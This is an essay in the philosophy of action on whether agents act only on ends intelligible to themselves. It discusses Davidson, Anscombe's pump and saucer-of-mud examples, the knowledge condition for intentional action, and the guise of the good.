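# Whether Agents Act Only on Ends They Can Understand Themselves Pursuing

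## What it means for an end to make sense to an agent

The philosophy of action studies what people do on purpose and how it differs from what merely happens to them. A man acts on purpose when he crosses town for a haircut, but not when his arm goes up because somebody tickles him in his sleep. Many philosophers of action hold that a person who acts for a reason must be able to make sense of what she is doing and what she is doing it for. They disagree about what making sense requires and how much of human action it explains.

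In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. His trip is an *intentional action* because the question "Why are you doing that?", which asks for his own reason, applies to it. This test comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which shaped much of the modern debate. An *end* is what someone acts for, and a *means* is what he does to reach it. Larry takes a bus to get to Gus's shop, and getting there is an intermediate end, which he pursues for the sake of the haircut. The haircut may also be an intermediate end, if he wants it for a job interview, or it may be a final end, if he wants it only because he likes his hair short.

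The same action can be described in many ways. Suppose Larry is walking to the bus to get to the barber, and he passes the window of his landlord, who remembers that Larry owes him rent. With the same walk, Larry intentionally goes to the barber and unintentionally reminds the landlord. So when philosophers ask whether an action makes sense to the person doing it, they mean the action under a description on which he does it intentionally.

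"Reason" is ambiguous too. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* ties it, roughly, to the judgement of a well-informed and impartial observer. An *explanatory reason* (many writers say "motivating reason") is the agent's own reason for acting, which explains the act whether or not it justifies it. If Gus has shut for the day, Larry's wish for a haircut still explains his trip, although he won't get one. If gas was leaking into Larry's kitchen when he left, there was an excellent normative reason for him to leave the house, but it doesn't explain why he left.

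### Davidson's account and its critics

Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) reprints the 1963 paper from which most later discussion of these explanations starts. Davidson argues that an action is explained by a *primary reason*, which consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, Larry wants to do something that will get his hair cut, and he believes that going to Gus will. Pro attitudes include desires, moral views, aesthetic principles and passing fancies. Someone can have a pro attitude towards an action without judging it worth doing. Davidson allows for a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint who never thinks, even as he gives in, that it would be worth it.

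He then sets two conditions. Under C1, R is the primary reason why someone did A, under the description d, only if R consists of a pro attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that A, under d, has that property. C2 adds that the primary reason is the cause of the action.

The action appears in a favourable light because of C1. We can build a short argument from Larry's attitude and belief: whatever gets my hair cut is desirable in that respect, going to Gus will get my hair cut, so going to Gus is desirable in that respect. From Larry's point of view there was, as Davidson puts it, "something to be said for the action". This is a very thin justification, and the paint drinker's act has it too.

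Davidson adds C2 because a desire and belief can match an action without being the reason for it. Suppose that Larry also likes cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. That desire and belief match the trip just as well, but Larry went for the haircut. Davidson explains the difference causally: the wish for a haircut caused him to go, and the wish for soda did not. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes need another way to tell which reason he acted on, a demand now known as Davidson's Challenge. Some answer it with counterfactuals: Larry would still have gone if Gus had run out of soda, and would have stayed at home if Gus had stopped cutting hair.

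Critics object that this account omits the agent's grasp of what he is doing, even though the belief in C1 is about his own action. The account treats that belief as a cause, and a belief can cause a movement without the agent's acting in light of it. Davidson himself supplied the standard example. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. An attitude and a belief of the right sort have caused the right movement, but he has not let go intentionally. Because of cases like this, Davidson took C1 and C2 to be insufficient and doubted that anyone could complete the list of conditions.

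One may try to repair the account, for instance by requiring that the agent's desire guide the movement throughout. Others think the problem is more basic. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, argues that Davidson's answer has made it hard to see where the agent's own reasons belong in the explanation of what she does. Jennifer Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, takes up J. David Velleman's complaint that the causal story leaves us looking for an agent "amid the workings of the mind". She would drop that story and look instead at the agent's place in the world. In Larry's case, a wish and a belief that together get him onto a bus would not be enough. He would also have to take the haircut as his reason for going, and go for that reason.

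O'Brien (2006), in *Davidson on Justification and Rationalization*, gives an example in which Sally wants to relieve her thirst, believes that opening the window will relieve it, and opens the window because of that desire and belief. C1 and C2 both hold, yet anyone who heard her reason would be baffled. O'Brien points out that we would start asking about her other beliefs, and might learn that she thinks of the open window as a signal to someone to send her a drink of water. This seems a fair objection to the two conditions taken alone. It is a weaker objection to Davidson's work as a whole, because he also gave rationality a central role in determining which beliefs and desires a person has, and O'Brien expressly sets that part of his philosophy aside. Also, although an onlooker would be baffled, Sally may find her own behaviour perfectly sensible.

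### The Intelligibility Constraint

A claim about Sally's side of the matter, and not the onlooker's, is the Intelligibility Constraint. Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, formulates it like this:

> If an agent φs for a reason, then φing is intelligible to her.

The letter φ stands for any verb of action. The claim holds in one direction only, since many things may be intelligible to a person without her doing them for a reason, or doing them at all.

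Boswell begins with a story that a man called Dave told a radio programme. Dave was walking down a quiet street one night when he saw a car coming, and it struck him that he should kneel in front of it. This made perfect sense to him, and he knelt. The car stopped and the driver asked what he was doing. Dave had no idea, and some 25 years later he still had none. If the Constraint is true, Dave did not kneel for a reason of his own. Boswell then imagines a sequel in which months of therapy uncover a repressed wish for his father's forgiveness. The wish would explain why Dave knelt, but it would not have been his reason in the sense that matters here, because at the time he could not have answered the question "Why?"

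If "intelligible" means only that the agent has some consideration in mind, the Constraint follows from the very idea of acting for a reason, and hardly anyone would dispute it. Boswell means something stronger, which he illustrates with a borrowed example. Someone is spray-painting his left shoe. He explains that the paint will make it weigh a little more than the right one. Asked why he wants that, he says he has no further reason and cannot see why anyone would ask. He has a consideration in mind, and he is right about the weight, but his action is still very odd.

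"Intelligible to the agent" could mean at least three things. Larry may *know what he is doing*, in that he can tell us he is on his way to the barber without having to watch himself to find out. Anscombe made this a mark of intentional action. He may *see a point in it*, something good about having his hair cut. According to the thesis of the guise of the good, everyone who acts for a reason sees something good in what they do. Or he may be able to *explain it by his own motives and character*. He is vain, he has an interview on Monday, and he always has his hair cut before interviews. Velleman holds that action as such aims at roughly this kind of self-understanding.

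Knowing what one is doing, being able to explain it, and seeing a point in it are different things. Suppose that Larry had his hair cut yesterday and now finds himself setting off for Gus's again. He knows where he is going but sees no point in it. (Dave was in much the same position, since he knew that he was kneeling.) Suppose Larry also knows that he heads for the barber's chair whenever he is anxious, and that he is anxious today. Then he can explain the trip, but he still sees no point in it. Now suppose instead that it is the day before his sister's wedding. Larry can see what would be good about tidy hair, so he sees a point in going, but he does not understand himself, because he has never before cared about tidy hair or his sister's opinion and cannot say why either should move him now.

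Knowledge is harder to separate out, because a person needs some idea of what he is doing before he can see a point in it. But that idea may fall short of knowledge. Suppose half the buses on the line now turn off before Gus's street, and Larry cannot tell which kind he has boarded. He is in fact on the right one. He can say what is good about going to the barber and why it is just like him to go, but he can honestly claim only that he *thinks* he is on his way there.

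It also matters whose understanding is in question. Anscombe often asks whether describing someone as wanting a certain thing makes sense to anybody, much as one might ask whether a grammatical sentence means anything. Boswell's Constraint concerns the agent's own understanding at the time she acts, so it does not help her meet it if somebody else could have seen sense in the same action.

### What intelligibility might explain

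Intelligibility could be necessary for acting for a reason without explaining anything. A single clear case of somebody who acts for a reason although her action makes no sense to her would refute the Constraint, but the absence of such cases wouldn't show that intelligibility explains why people act. Larry's wish for a haircut, for example, might cause him to cross town and also, as a by-product, make the trip look sensible to him. Boswell guards against this reading of the guise of the good by specifying that, on that thesis, people act *because of* the good they see and don't merely see some good whenever they act.

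Intelligibility might unify what an agent does in a modest sense. Larry can see catching the bus, sitting in the chair and paying Gus as parts of one action because he does each of them in the course of getting his hair cut. Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the Kantian tradition, has a more demanding kind of unity in mind. She holds that an action is properly a person's own only if the person as a whole produces it, through an inner organisation that she compares to the constitution of a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* uses this comparison to challenge her view. Liberal states do not try to make everything that happens within their borders their own act, and markets coordinate people without any such attempt, so it is unclear why a person should need tighter control than a state does.

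An agent's goals can hang together as well, or fail to, and "coherence" among goals covers several different conditions.

*Means-end coherence* is intending the means one believes necessary to the ends one intends. If Larry intends to have his hair cut today and believes he must leave by noon to manage it, but does not intend to leave by noon, he is means-end incoherent. He would not be if he merely wanted a haircut. Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his theory of planning, explains this difference by the purpose of intentions, which is to settle what we will do so that we can stop deliberating and arrange other things around it. An intention cannot serve that purpose if we leave out the steps it needs.

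A set of goals is *jointly achievable* if at least one course of action open to the agent would realise all of them. Every pair of goals in a set can be jointly achievable even when the whole set is not. If Larry has 40 pounds, and a haircut, a lunch and a theatre ticket cost 20 pounds each, he can pay for any two of them but not all three.

An agent's ranking of her options is *complete* if, for any two options A and B, she ranks A at least as high as B or B at least as high as A. It is *transitive* if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. Larry violates transitivity if he ranks a haircut above a swim, a swim above a nap and a nap above a haircut. His ranking is incomplete if he treats the haircut and the swim as *incommensurable options*, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

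Finally, goals may *fit a recognisable character*, meaning that they look like the goals of a particular sort of person, whom Larry or his friends could describe. This condition is stricter than Davidson's. He also speaks of reasons as showing that an action coheres with the agent's traits, but he includes short-lived and uncharacteristic traits, so a sudden whim qualifies. Fit with character is also independent of the other conditions. A woman's goals might be within her means, well planned and perfectly ranked, yet look as if she chose them at random. Someone who is chronically indecisive can lack a complete ranking of goals and still have a character that everybody recognises.

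### Constitutive aims

Some philosophers think that all actions share an aim, in addition to the particular ends that people have in acting. They usually explain the idea by comparison with belief. To believe that Gus is open is to take it to be true that he is open, whereas someone can daydream that Gus is open without caring whether he is. In this sense belief aims at truth, and this aim sets a standard for beliefs. If Gus is shut, Larry's belief that he is open is faulty as a belief, even if it cheered Larry up. A *constitutive aim* of action would likewise be an aim that behaviour must have in order to count as action. An action that failed to achieve this aim would still be an action, though a defective one, just as a false belief is still a belief.

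The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that may suggest that all actions share an aim. Someone dreams all her life of moving to Seattle and finally does. She learns nothing important about the city that she did not already know, yet she completely regrets having pursued the move. She got what she wanted but seems to have failed at something. Perhaps she failed at an aim that all actions share, which philosophers have variously proposed to be happiness, the good, self-understanding and several other things. But perhaps the move just interfered with her other ends. Kieran Setiya denies that there is any aim that all actions share.

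Even if there is such an aim, agents need not be aware of it. Boswell describes a theory on which certain dispositions guide all agents, and an agent's good is whatever she would want if she exercised those dispositions perfectly. The dispositions would steer her towards her good whether or not she was aware of it. Action would then have a constitutive aim, but this would not settle whether what people do for reasons has to make sense to them.

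## The man at the pump: knowing what one is doing

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) imagines a man working the handle of a pump that sends drinking water to a house. Somebody has put a slow poison into the source, and the people in the house won't notice its effects until it is too late to cure them. They are the leaders of a powerful state, who live there with their families and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner has calculated that better men will take power if these people die, and he has explained all this to the man at the pump. Anscombe uses the case to ask which of the many true descriptions of the man's behaviour describe something he is doing intentionally.

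Many descriptions of what the man is doing are true. He is moving his arm up and down, contracting muscles with Latin names, and making the pump click in a noticeable rhythm. He is also casting a shadow on a rockery, and from one spot the shadow looks like a face.

### The chain of answers

Suppose we ask the man why he is moving his arm up and down, and he says he is pumping. We ask why he is pumping, and he says they need water up at the house. When we ask why he wants those people to have water, he mutters, "To polish that lot off."

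Each answer gives his reason for the thing we asked about, and it usually also tells us something more that he is doing. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the answer to "Why?" is often a further description of the same action. So we get four descriptions: he is moving his arm (A), working the pump (B), replenishing the water supply (C) and poisoning the people in the house (D). He does not have to get through these one after another, as a cook first chops and then fries. He makes one movement, and because the handle drives a pump, the pump feeds the house and the water contains poison, that movement is also the pumping, the supplying and the poisoning. (Anscombe admits a difficulty about *when* he poisons them, since they may not drink for hours.)

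The four descriptions are ordered from means to ends. Reading from D back to A shows how he is poisoning the household, and reading from A to D shows why he is moving his arm. This order is in what he is doing, and his answers make it explicit. Anscombe does not suppose that he thought through these steps beforehand.

He also cannot put anything he likes into the chain. If he admits that his pumping will get no water to the house, he cannot claim to be pumping to supply it. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, recalls another of Anscombe's examples, a man who says he is going upstairs to get his camera although he knows it is in the basement. Because he knows where it is, getting the camera does not explain why he is going upstairs.

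The chain also ends. The man at the pump hopes that the new government will bring in a golden age. Millgram argues that he is changing the government by pumping but not bringing in a golden age, because he has no working idea of how a change of government would lead to one. We can still ask what is so good about a golden age. The answer would be what Anscombe calls a desirability characterisation, which shows what is good about the thing he wants but does not describe another thing he is doing.

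### "I was not aware I was doing that"

Larry's walk past his landlord was intentional under one description but not under another. Anscombe uses the agent's own reply to tell such descriptions apart. Suppose a man is sawing a plank without knowing it belongs to Smith. If we ask why he is sawing Smith's plank, and he truthfully replies that he was not aware he was doing that, our question does not apply. He is sawing the plank intentionally, but not under the description "sawing Smith's plank".

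In Anscombe's version, the pumping man has noticed that the pump clicks anyway and beats out the rhythm for fun, so he is doing that intentionally too. In *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life at the University of Notre Dame, he replies that he did not realise he was tapping out a rhythm, so he is not doing it intentionally, even though the clicks could be exactly alike in both versions. Someone who answers "For no particular reason" can still be acting intentionally, because he accepts the question "Why?" and merely has no reason to give.

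The reply may be a lie, and sometimes it is hard to interpret. If the man with the saw said he did not know he was sawing a plank, we might wonder whether he had ever learned the word "plank".

But being aware of doing something is not enough to make it intentional. The man at the pump may notice that his shadow makes a face on the rockery without casting it on purpose. He may also know about the poison and say that he doesn't care, since he is only doing his job. On Anscombe's account, he would be intentionally pumping but not intentionally poisoning anyone, however a court might judge him. He cannot make this true just by saying it. She suggests telling him that the poison is old and won't work, and watching how he reacts. If he swears and goes to find fresh poison, we have reason to think he was lying.

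### The cause of what it understands

Anscombe claims that the man knows *without observation* what he is intentionally doing. She introduces the idea by noting that people can normally tell how their arms and legs are positioned without looking, and that they know about the jerk the body sometimes gives as they fall asleep. The jerk is involuntary, so this sort of knowledge is not limited to intentional action. She thinks an agent's knowledge is special because it is *practical*, or, in a phrase she takes from Thomas Aquinas, "the cause of what it understands".

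She illustrates this with a man who goes round town buying what is on his shopping list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. But if the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. If the man's own list has "butter" on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and crossing out "butter" would not correct it. Like his list, the man's knowledge of what he is doing sets a standard for his behaviour as well as describing it.

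It remains puzzling how knowledge could cause the thing known. Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, develops the suggestion that it is a *formal cause*, Aristotle's term for whatever makes some material into a thing of a certain kind, rather than the more obvious suggestion that a thought comes first and sets the body moving. Chalk marks on a blackboard, for example, make up a sentence only because they mean something. Schwenkler applies the idea to a woman called Vashti, who is moving her hand to crack an egg, to make a soufflé, for her daughter's breakfast. Without her knowledge of what she is doing, the same movements might belong to making an omelette, or lunch. The remaining facts about her hand and the egg would not settle that she is doing one of these things in order to do another.

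But perhaps this account leaves the agent's knowledge with no effect on what he does. Wittgenstein imagined leaves that think "Now I'll go this way" as the wind blows them about. Their thoughts might order their movements as means and ends without affecting where they went. Schwenkler therefore adds that agents use their knowledge to keep the action on course. If the shopper picks up a packet and realises that it is margarine, he puts it back and looks for butter. Someone who picked up the packet just to see what it was would only correct his belief about it.

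I think this addition is needed, although it brings Anscombe closer to her opponents. Guiding a movement is a causal process, and Schwenkler leaves open whether someone who explains action by beliefs and desires could adopt the whole account. Anscombe wanted to rule out the idea that an intention is a separate mental item added to a movement. Millgram says plainly that none of her arguments for this is persuasive on its own. Michael Bratman, for example, can reply that the mental item *directs* the movement and so has to fit it. Millgram thinks Anscombe's better point is that once we can see the order within the action, the mechanism that produces it is a matter for cognitive scientists.

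Schwenkler also disagrees with Anscombe about whether practical knowledge can rest on observation. Anscombe imagines someone who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or getting any reports, and who nevertheless knows what is being built. She grants that real directors use their eyes, but denies that their practical knowledge ever rests on what they see. Aquinas had developed the notion of practical knowledge to describe how God knows creation, but a man at a pump, unlike God, depends on materials that are already there, such as pipes. If he glances at a gauge to see whether the cistern is filling, and pumps harder when it isn't, his knowledge rests partly on perception but still guides what he does, so it seems right to call it practical.

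### One action and several projects

An arm movement, a flow of water and several deaths belong to a single action because they are ordered as means and ends. But this order unifies only what the man does for the sake of the same end. The rhythm he beats out for fun serves a different end from the poisoning, although he does both with the same arm.

Other projects may be less closely connected. Suppose the man is courting the daughter of one of the party chiefs. He buys flowers to please her, and he wants to please her so that she will marry him. He can give coherent reasons for buying the flowers and for working the pump, yet he is poisoning the woman he hopes to marry. We could ask "Why?" about each action in turn without finding this out.

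Candace Vogler, a philosopher who builds on Anscombe, nevertheless thinks the order of means and ends is the only thing that reasons for action always require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her *calculative view* with a salad. The cook chops hazelnuts, slices persimmons, adds watercress and tosses everything with the dressing, and then the salad is done. Each step makes sense as a step towards the finished salad. If the cook goes on chopping nuts afterwards, the chopping no longer makes sense. Vogler holds that when someone has a reason to do something, she always or almost always has a reason of this kind, namely that it is part of what she is doing or a step towards finishing it.

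Vogler allows that people have other kinds of reasons, but she thinks these are optional and vary from person to person. An agent does not need a grand conception of the good life to act intelligibly. Vogler compares theories that require such a conception to a model of rationality based on something like paranoia, presumably because a paranoiac sees everything as part of one design. She also accepts that someone can be thoroughly wicked without being irrational, which is where her book *Reasonably Vicious* gets its title.

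This modesty is attractive, since most people who make a salad are not carrying out a plan of life. But the man in Boswell's example spray-paints his left shoe to make it slightly heavier than the right, and can say nothing about why he wants that. He has a stopping point, and each squirt of paint takes him nearer to it, so on the calculative view his action is in order. Vogler can say that we find it odd only because we do not share his end, but the man cannot see anything in that end either. Anscombe would ask for more, since she thinks an action as a whole normally needs a point as well as a place to stop.

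### The carbon copier and the cistern

Anscombe seems to accept that whoever is doing something intentionally must know that she is doing it, a condition Kirley (2022) formulates in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*. Davidson produced the best-known counterexample. A man intends to make ten legible copies by writing on the top sheet of a stack of paper interleaved with carbon paper. The marks transfer to the sheets below if he presses hard enough, but he does not know whether the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet, and he is not confident that it is. Davidson thinks that if it is, the man is making ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is.

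Defenders of the knowledge condition reply that it matters whether the man gets another try. If he can check the bottom sheet and, finding it blank, start again with a harder pen, then "He is making ten copies" may be true of him even during an attempt that fails, just as "She was making a salad" may be true of someone who answered the telephone halfway through and never finished. He knows he is engaged in this larger undertaking, so he knows he is making ten copies. If he gets only one try, because someone will take the stack away as soon as he lifts his pen, defenders say that his success is too much like winning a lottery for him to have made the copies intentionally.

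The first half of this reply is convincing and probably covers most ordinary copying. The second half is weaker, because a single attempt does not have to be a gamble. The man may have a strong hand and a good pen, and be pressing as hard as such a job usually requires, while still being unsure about the tenth sheet. It is unclear why having no second stack to try would make his action unintentional.

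Schwenkler makes trouble for the condition with the pump itself. Anscombe grants that if the water is pouring out of a hole in the pipe, it is not true that the man is replenishing the supply, however sincerely he believes that he is. The same goes if he is working the wrong pump. So there are limits to how much failure the phrase "is replenishing" can absorb. And if an agent can be wrong about what he is doing, he can also be right by luck. Schwenkler describes two ways in which this might happen:

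- The pipe is generally unreliable, but today the water happens to be getting through.
- There are two indistinguishable pumps, of which only one feeds the chiefs' house. The man has noticed only that one, and has set to work at it.

In both cases the man believes that he is replenishing the chiefs' water supply, and he is. But much like Larry on a bus that could easily have been the wrong one, he seems only to *think* he is doing it. Schwenkler does not require certainty. He allows that the man might know what he is doing if there were ten pumps and nine of them fed the house.

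These cases rest on a fairly general argument. Someone knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it, a requirement philosophers call *safety*. But she can do something intentionally even if she could easily have been wrong in thinking she was doing it. So she can do it intentionally without knowing that she is doing it.

Critics may reject the second step because luck undermines intentional action too. A novice who hits the bullseye with his first dart has not hit it intentionally, even if he was aiming at it. This objection is reasonable for the unreliable pipe, where the man has no control over whether the water arrives, but I find it much harder to apply to the two pumps. There his luck lay in coming to the right pump, and once he is at it, his pumping fills the cistern in the ordinary way. J. Adam Carter and Joshua Shepherd draw the distinction needed here. They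 agree that intentional action involves control and that control excludes a certain kind of luck, but they argue that it can do so without requiring knowledge.

Schwenkler discusses a more ambitious defence of Anscombe by Sebastian Rödl. Rödl argues that practical reasoning ends in acting, so when it goes well there is no gap between thinking that something is the thing to do and doing it. On his view, the knowledge one gains by such reasoning is already knowledge that one is doing it. Schwenkler replies that human beings have this power only fallibly. The man at the lucky pump lacks only a fact about the plumbing. He is not weak-willed or at odds with himself, and his reasoning has led to exactly the action he meant to perform.

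### What people say when asked

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own judgement about these cases. In *Intentional Action Without Knowledge* (2021), Vekony, Mele and Rose asked non-philosophers about simpler ones. They tested a cautious version of the condition, which requires only that the agent know *or be aware* that she is doing the thing. They also avoided stories with good or bad outcomes, because the outcome had affected people's answers in an earlier study. In that study, people read about a chief executive who launches a product without knowing what it will do to the environment. When it did harm, 58 per cent said he had harmed the environment intentionally, but when it helped, only 7 per cent said he had helped intentionally.

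Vekony and colleagues ran two studies, each with 250 adults in the United States recruited online. Each participant read one of five stories and rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that the agent knew they were performing the action, that they were aware of performing it, and that they performed it intentionally. The first study's stories concerned skilled actions. Andy, who makes 92 per cent of his free throws in basketball, takes a shot. Just as the ball leaves his hands, lightning cuts the power and thunder drowns out the sound, so he cannot tell that the ball has gone in. The second study's stories concerned habits. Suzy locks her front door while thinking about her day, and when she reaches her car she wonders whether she locked the door.

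| Average rating (1–7) | Skilled actions | Habitual actions |
|---|---|---|
| Did it intentionally | 5.06 | 4.88 |
| Knew she or he was doing it | 2.38 | 3.32 |
| Was aware of doing it | 2.20 | 3.05 |

The pattern was fairly consistent across the stories, although in a story about golf the rating for "intentionally" was not reliably above the midpoint of 4. In the study of habits, many participants did not accept that the agent was unaware, even though the story about Suzy called her "completely unaware". Only 133 of the 250 rated both knowledge and awareness below the midpoint. Those 133 gave "intentionally" an average rating of 4.38, slightly above the midpoint.

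A defender of Anscombe could reply that Andy has already let go of the ball when the lights go out, so his knowledge has nothing left to guide, and that he certainly knew he was taking a shot. Suzy, too, could probably have said what she was doing if someone had stopped her with her key in the lock and asked.

The method also has a problem. Vekony and Renee Rushing found that people will say an agent did something intentionally even when it never happened. According to Florida State University's *Graduate students Renee Rushing and Romy Vekony publish article in Analysis*, they take this to suggest that asking directly whether someone acted intentionally is unreliable. Participants may have heard "Andy intentionally sank the shot" as little more than "Andy meant to". I would therefore put more weight on the two pump cases than on the 500 participants' answers.

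### Weaker conditions

One could require belief in place of knowledge. The man at the lucky pump meets this requirement, since he truly believes that he is supplying the chiefs' house. Schwenkler holds that to supply the house intentionally by pumping, he must at least think of his pumping as supplying it and be ready to adjust what he does. (Velleman goes further and identifies an intention with a kind of belief that makes itself true.) But the carbon copier hopes that he is making ten copies without having a settled belief that he is.

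One could also hold that actions are intentional to different degrees. Hadisi (2024), in *Autonomy as Practical Understanding*, points out that people speak of "very intentional" and "less intentional" acts, and that someone who jumps up and down on winning the lottery has less control over what he does than someone who resigns from her job after deliberating. Hadisi then matches levels of action to levels of understanding. An agent acts in a minimally intentional way if she knows how to do something and has a merely true practical belief that she is doing it. Her action is fully intentional if she has practical knowledge, and autonomous, or completely self-governed, if she acts from practical understanding of what she is doing.

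The highest level is meant to account for a familiar experience. A woman asks an unfair question at a friend's lecture, then realizes with shame that jealousy got the better of her. She asked the question, and others may fairly blame her for it, but asking it was not fully her own act, as most of her actions are. Hadisi's scheme can also accommodate skill and habit, because it allows knowledge to be implicit. An expert pianist can control her fingers without attending to them, and perhaps Suzy does not have to attend to her key either.

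The lower levels fit the cases less well. The man at the lucky pump has a true belief without knowledge, so his poisoning of the household should count as minimally intentional. Yet he has thought about it, he wants to do it, and he would fetch more poison if he needed to. An unnoticed second pump behind a hedge may affect what he knows, but it is hard to believe that it makes his poisoning any less deliberate.

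Millgram's recent reading gives knowledge another role. He reads Anscombe as saying that knowing what one is doing is part of what is desirable about acting intentionally at all, and that someone who asked why anybody would want such knowledge would be very unlike the rest of us. Millgram says this of all intentional actions, so the copier is an awkward case for him too, though even the copier would presumably like to know whether the tenth sheet is coming out.

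A third way to weaken the condition is to require only that the agent know what he is doing under *some* description. The copier knows that he is writing and pressing hard, and the man at the pump knows that he is pumping. This requirement alone is very weak, since a man could know that he was moving his arm and have no idea what for. It becomes more plausible if we add that the agent must be able to say what he is doing it *for*, whether or not he knows that he is succeeding. The Intelligibility Constraint seems to require no more knowledge than this. If someone asks the copier why he is pressing so hard, he can answer at once, without looking at the tenth sheet.

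## The saucer of mud and the radio man: seeing a point in an action

The carbon copier can say at once why he is pressing so hard, and most people would see the use of ten legible copies. Anscombe imagines someone who wants a saucer of mud. We ask him what he wants it for, or what would be good about having it, and he replies that he merely wants it and doesn't want it for anything.

Anscombe thinks this reply leaves the word "want" without meaning. If he insists on having the mud, she writes, "we want to know what the having amounts to". He might protest that, according to the philosophers, people can want anything, so he need not show that mud is in any way desirable. She calls this "fair nonsense". The mud itself isn't the trouble, since we would stop asking if he told us he was going to plug a leaking pipe with it.

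An answer that lets us stop asking in this way contains a *desirability characterisation*, a description of the wanted thing that shows what is good about it. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, gives the example of a farmer going to market to buy a Jersey cow. We can ask what he wants a Jersey cow for, and he says that any farm like his could do with one. We may not know why such a farm could do with a Jersey cow, but it would be absurd to go on and ask why he wants something his farm could do with.

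"It's a good thing to have" is not a desirability characterisation. Gosling explains that, on Anscombe's view, someone who says this has told us only that there is an answer and must still give it, perhaps by saying that the thing is pleasant or healthy. He may be mistaken about the thing, but in a passage that *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes, Anscombe adds that the good he has in mind must really be "one of the many forms of good". So the man with the saucer could wrongly believe that mud is healthy, but wanting something that weighs exactly 300 grams would not make that weight a form of good.

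A desirability characterisation does not settle what someone will do, either. Gosling considers a diner who thinks lobster is both tasty and indigestible. He may eat it because it is tasty and keep two indigestion tablets on his side plate. He sees a point in both eating the lobster and sparing his stomach, but that does not make the two ends compatible.

Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, objects that the man's words puzzle us only because he has not finished his sentence. Someone who says he wants a fish means he wants to eat one if he is in a restaurant, and to catch one if he is on a river bank with a rod. We fill in the rest without noticing because we know what people usually do with fish, but nobody knows what people usually do with saucers of mud. Suppose the man says he wants somebody to bring him a saucer of mud and place it in his hands.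 Now we know exactly what he wants, which is why we find him weird. Lenman thinks Anscombe has confused being unable to tell what someone wants with being unable to see why anyone would want it. The man's words would be nonsense only if we could not tell what he wanted.

Lenman seems right about the meaning of "want". But Tenenbaum, in *The Guise of the Good*, recalls another of Anscombe's examples. A man hunts out all the green books in his house and spreads them carefully on the roof. We know exactly what he is doing, but if he says he is doing it for no particular reason, we cannot make sense of him. Someone drumming his fingers on a table can give that answer without puzzling anybody, but it is much stranger from a man who has gone to so much trouble. Lenman can agree that the man on the roof is baffling, so the dispute is about what would make him intelligible to us. For Boswell's Intelligibility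 Constraint, it also matters whether the man is baffled by his own action.

### A disposition to turn on radios

In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn imagines a man in an odd state that makes him turn on any radio he comes across. He doesn't do it to hear music or the news, or for any other further purpose, and he doesn't care whether the radio is tuned to a station.

Quinn was arguing against philosophers who think that attitudes such as desires can give people reasons without any evaluation of what they desire. The radio man is disposed to turn radios on, so we could predict what he would do in an electrical shop. If his disposition counts as a pro attitude, he even satisfies Davidson's condition C1, because he favours turning radios on and believes that he is about to turn one on. But if we ask him why he does it, he can only report the disposition, from which we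 learn something about how he works but not what he sees in turning radios on. As Boswell says, the most obvious thing he lacks is any idea of the point of doing it.

Quinn held that the radio man has no reason to turn on radios, and no reason to take the means either. One might object that he has a reason to cross the room, which is to turn on the radio. He walks for the sake of turning the knob, just as the man at the pump moves his arm for the sake of pumping, so on Vogler's calculative view his walking is in order. Boswell, who discusses this objection, suggests that Quinn's most coherent position would be that the radio man acts with a goal but not for a reason. If that is right, someone's actions can be unified as means to an end without having a point. The radio man might plan a whole afternoon around visiting houses with radios, and carry out the plan efficiently, without seeing any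 point in it.

### The argument for the guise of the good

The saucer of mud and the radio both seem to lack something good that the agent could see in what he is after. The idea that people always see some good in what they pursue is at least as old as Plato. Its usual name comes from Thomas Aquinas, who wrote in the *Summa Theologiae* that whatever we will, we will *sub ratione boni*, or under the aspect of good. With the Intelligibility Constraint as a premise, we can argue for it like this:

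1. If someone acts for a reason, her action is intelligible to her.
2. An action is intelligible to someone only if, and because, she sees some good in it.
3. So if someone acts for a reason, she sees some good in her action.

Odd cases are not the only support for step 2. Tenenbaum asks us to imagine someone who is pumping water so that it can flow another mile south. We would naturally ask why he wants it to go south. If he says that he wants it to reach children who would otherwise have no clean water, we have no need to ask anything more. Of his two answers, only the one about the children tells us what good he sees in pumping. (Philosophers who think that people sometimes knowingly do what they see as bad in every way reject step 2 altogether.)

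The conclusion is a little weaker than the guise of the good, the view that people act *because of* the good they see. Step 3 leaves open whether the good an agent sees moves her to act.

Joseph Raz tries to supply this link. Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, begins with a version of the thesis that consists of three propositions and a conclusion:

1. When people act intentionally, they act for reasons, as they see them.
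2. To specify the intention that makes an action intentional is to identify central features of those reasons.
3. A fact is a reason for an action because it shows that the action has some value.
4. So people act intentionally in, and because of, the belief that there is some good in what they do.

Raz's argument for this starts from Anscombe's claim that people know what they are intentionally doing. Someone can also know about an accident he is causing, so this knowledge alone doesn't make an action intentional. Raz thinks an intentional action is one that the agent's beliefs about it lead her to do, and that those beliefs guide until it is finished. This suggests that she approves of the action, given what she believes about it, and since value is what we approve of, she must think it has some value. Raz compares intention with fear, which is partly a belief that one is in danger, since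 a bodily feeling alone would not be fear. Similarly, he thinks an intention is partly a belief that something about the action is attractive.

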